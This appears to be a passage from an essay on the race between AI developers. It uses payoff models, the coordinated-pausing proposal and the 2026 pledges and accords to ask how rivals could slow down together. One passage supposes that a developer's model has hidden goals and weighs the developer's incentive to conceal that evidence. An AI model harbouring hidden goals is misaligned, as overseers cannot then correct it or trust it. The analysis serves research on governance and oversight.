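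Many people think the race is instead a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrated that view by valuing mutual restraint at 3 and racing alone at 4. They then lowered the value of racing alone to 3, arguing that a winner might not be able to dominate its rivals, who could steal its models or sabotage its data centers. With those values, a developer with any doubt about its rival would still race, though they cautioned that only the order of the values matters much. They also argued that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

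*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of coming second can keep rivals racing however large the potential disaster is. The assurance game helps explain when this is true, because in that game the danger encourages restraint only if each side thinks the other might stop. Suppose that if either side races, both suffer an extra 10 units of expected damage. A would then pause if it thought B was more than about 15 percent likely to pause, compared with 67 percent without the extra damage. But if A is certain that B will race, the damage comes whatever A does, so its size gives A no reason to stop.

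In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a model of two firms that continually adjust how fast they develop AI. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are stable. If it is high, racing is no longer stable.

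Suppose safety advances half as fast as capabilities can, and full-speed progress by both firms would raise their profits by 20 percent a year. Suppose also that letting capabilities get ahead of safety carries a constant risk of disaster. If that risk exceeds about 10 percent a year, the firms earn more when both keep pace with safety than when both race. But each firm also has to resist pulling ahead alone, which is harder if companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

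This conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose a level of safety only once, so they can't reward restraint or respond to cheating. Together with Fudenberg and Koh's model, it suggests that A and B should share information about their capabilities as part of an agreement to respond to it, and be wary of sharing it earlier. If two fierce rivals learn each other's capabilities in talks that then fail, the risk of disaster in the earlier table rises from 50 to 67 percent.

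### How the prospect of a deal could backfire

A and B may race for a better bargaining position before they sign. In Forethought's model, where the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser 1, each gets 5,000 if they sign when their odds of winning are even. If A first raises its chance of winning to 60 percent and they split the surplus evenly, A gets only about 5,106. But under the Nash bargaining solution, which accounts for how much each side fears a breakdown, A gets about 5,940. B has the same incentive, and if both speed up equally, they still get 5,000 each after taking extra risks. They could avoid this by basing the terms on their relative positions at a past date.

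A deal that depends on F also gives B a reason not to look for hidden goals. Suppose F is true, and control is worth $3 billion to A and $1 billion to B. If B keeps quiet, it faces a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing, so it expects $700 million. If B reports the evidence, it loses control and gets nothing. A could offer $800 million for an honest report and still be $2.2 billion better off. B would have little reason to report falsely, because control would be worth $3 billion to B if F were false. The reward would have to be part of the original contract, since B might otherwise destroy the evidence before anyone offered one.

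Leaving out a third developer, C, is risky too. If A and B are ten months ahead of C and slow to half speed, C catches up after 20 months. A and B gain at most ten extra months for safety work unless C slows down as well. Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that nobody makes a sacrifice while others carry on. But C could then block the deal or demand large concessions for joining.

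C may also react badly to being excluded. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, three teams with an enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities face a 33 percent risk of disaster. If A and B merge and enmity stays the same, the risk falls to zero. But if the merger raises enmity to 0.9, the risk rises to 44 percent instead.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a scheme that would let developers lose less by being honest about a dangerous model. As Felstead describes it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate the capability, reduce the danger, and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Some versions rely on public pressure, while others use a shared auditor or a formal agreement.

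This is a contingent agreement triggered by a failed test. B would find it easier to accept than the deal on F, because B wouldn't lose its position by admitting that a model was dangerous. If B paused alone for three months, its rivals would gain three months on it, but if they all paused, B's lead would stay about the same.

The scheme has weaknesses. A developer that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test, especially if the pause gave it time to catch up in other ways. The developers would also have to agree on which models are similar, and a company with an unusual training method could claim that its models were different enough to continue. Antitrust law is also an obstacle to the more formal versions.

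### The offers and accords of 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all AI developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, made a conditional offer in *When AI builds itself*. AI was already speeding up the company's research, and future systems might be able to design their successors without human help, known as recursive self-improvement. If developers had reliable ways to check on each other, the institute wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said a credible pause must also specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but didn't propose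 answers.

Anthropic risked little by making the offer, because the necessary checks didn't exist and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Outlook Business quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thought Anthropic had no real intention of pausing and was preparing for its stock market listing. That is hard to rule out, but a company that sincerely wanted a joint pause would make the same offer, since pausing alone would mostly change who was ahead. A rival could test Anthropic's sincerity by accepting.

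In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement didn't ask any company to slow down yet. They signed as individuals, so it didn't commit their employers to anything.

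Amodei went further on September 12. His plan had three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries on safety standards and speed limits, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the plan's several possible levels of international agreement. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

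Rivals replied within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would bring in embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of the replies set a speed or a date, but they may still have been useful, because in an assurance game each developer needs reason to believe the others would stop too.

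David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that refusing would show they were trying to capture their regulators or influence the election. In an assurance game, a developer's refusal to pause alone is poor evidence of bad faith. But Sacks challenged both companies at once, which is harder to dismiss. Their best answers were the antitrust risk and competition from China. Amodei had acknowledged that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

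On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord has four layers of protection: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of each company's board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only a start (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

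The accord doesn't require anyone to slow down, so a company could set up all four layers and train its next model as fast as before. The layers might still help A and B, because a deal on F would need internal records and outside auditors.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and slow the most advanced work more generally. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun to follow these principles voluntarily. He rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, but added that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". That promise depends on a fact much like F, but only Anthropic would judge whether it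 was true.

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Verification | Adjudicator | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails a safety test | Developers of similar models pause | Tests, by a shared auditor in one version | The auditor, in that version | Depends on the version |
| Anthropic's June offer | Other leading developers verifiably slow or pause | Anthropic expects to do the same | Systems that don't exist yet | Not settled | None |
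| July statement | None | None for companies; asks the US government for help | Tools still to be developed | None | None |
| Amodei's September plan | None for the first step | Anthropic admits evaluators; others should coordinate | Embedded evaluators | Not settled | None unless governments act |
| White House Accord | None | Controls, audits and board oversight | Internal teams and outside auditors | Each company's board committee | None in law |
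| Amodei's November essay | A new law, for most duties | Testing, evaluators and speed limits | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Up to lawmakers | Up to lawmakers |

Only coordinated pausing and the June offer make a slowdown depend on a stated event, and under the June offer the slowdown depends on what rivals do rather than on how dangerous the technology is. None of the 2026 initiatives legally binds a developer to slow down. A formal version of coordinated pausing could, but nobody has signed one.

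All six concern pace or safeguards, and none would transfer control from one developer to another. That probably makes them easier to accept, because companies can slow down together without agreeing on who should be in charge, and they can speed up again if the arrangement fails. But each developer still wants to be ahead if the race resumes after a pause. A and B could combine the two approaches by pausing while an arbiter investigates F, and then transferring control according to the result.

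### People outside the deal

Even a deal that works perfectly for A and B may be bad for everyone else. Each developer considers only what it wants, but a disaster could kill people who had no part in the negotiations. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $10 billion by racing and lose $100 billion in a disaster. It will race if doing so adds less than 10 percentage points to the risk. If the disaster would also cost other people $900 billion, and they gain nothing from the race, racing is worthwhile overall only if it adds less than 1 percentage point. Both developers might therefore accept an added risk of 5 percentage points that almost nobody else would.

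Outsiders can also lose from too much caution. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a long pause could mean other patients die waiting for treatments. A and B might also use safety as an excuse to reduce competition and charge their customers more. So it isn't enough to require that any deal between rivals slow them down.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry write its own rules at all. Karpf thought Amodei was probably sincere, but argued that his proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. Karpf also doubted that embedded evaluators would stay independent without government enforcement, since they might earn several times as much by joining the company they were evaluating.

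This objection applies even more strongly to A and B's deal, because it would decide who controls a system that could overrule everyone, whereas a promise to admit evaluators affects how a company works. If the two companies later found the terms inconvenient, they could rewrite them together, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with theirs.

A government could answer part of the objection by setting or approving the terms. It could require the same minimum safeguards whichever developer was in charge, make the arbiter publish its reasons, and forbid changes without government consent. In his November essay, Amodei accepts the need for legislation, so he and Karpf disagree more about how much influence companies should have over the rules than about whether governments should act.

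But governments have interests of their own. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and an administration eager to beat China might approve a deal that leaves people in other countries exposed to serious risks. Fudenberg and Koh also note critics' concern that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. A regulator could reduce that danger by letting C join A and B's deal on the same terms and letting people outside all three companies challenge it before it takes effect.
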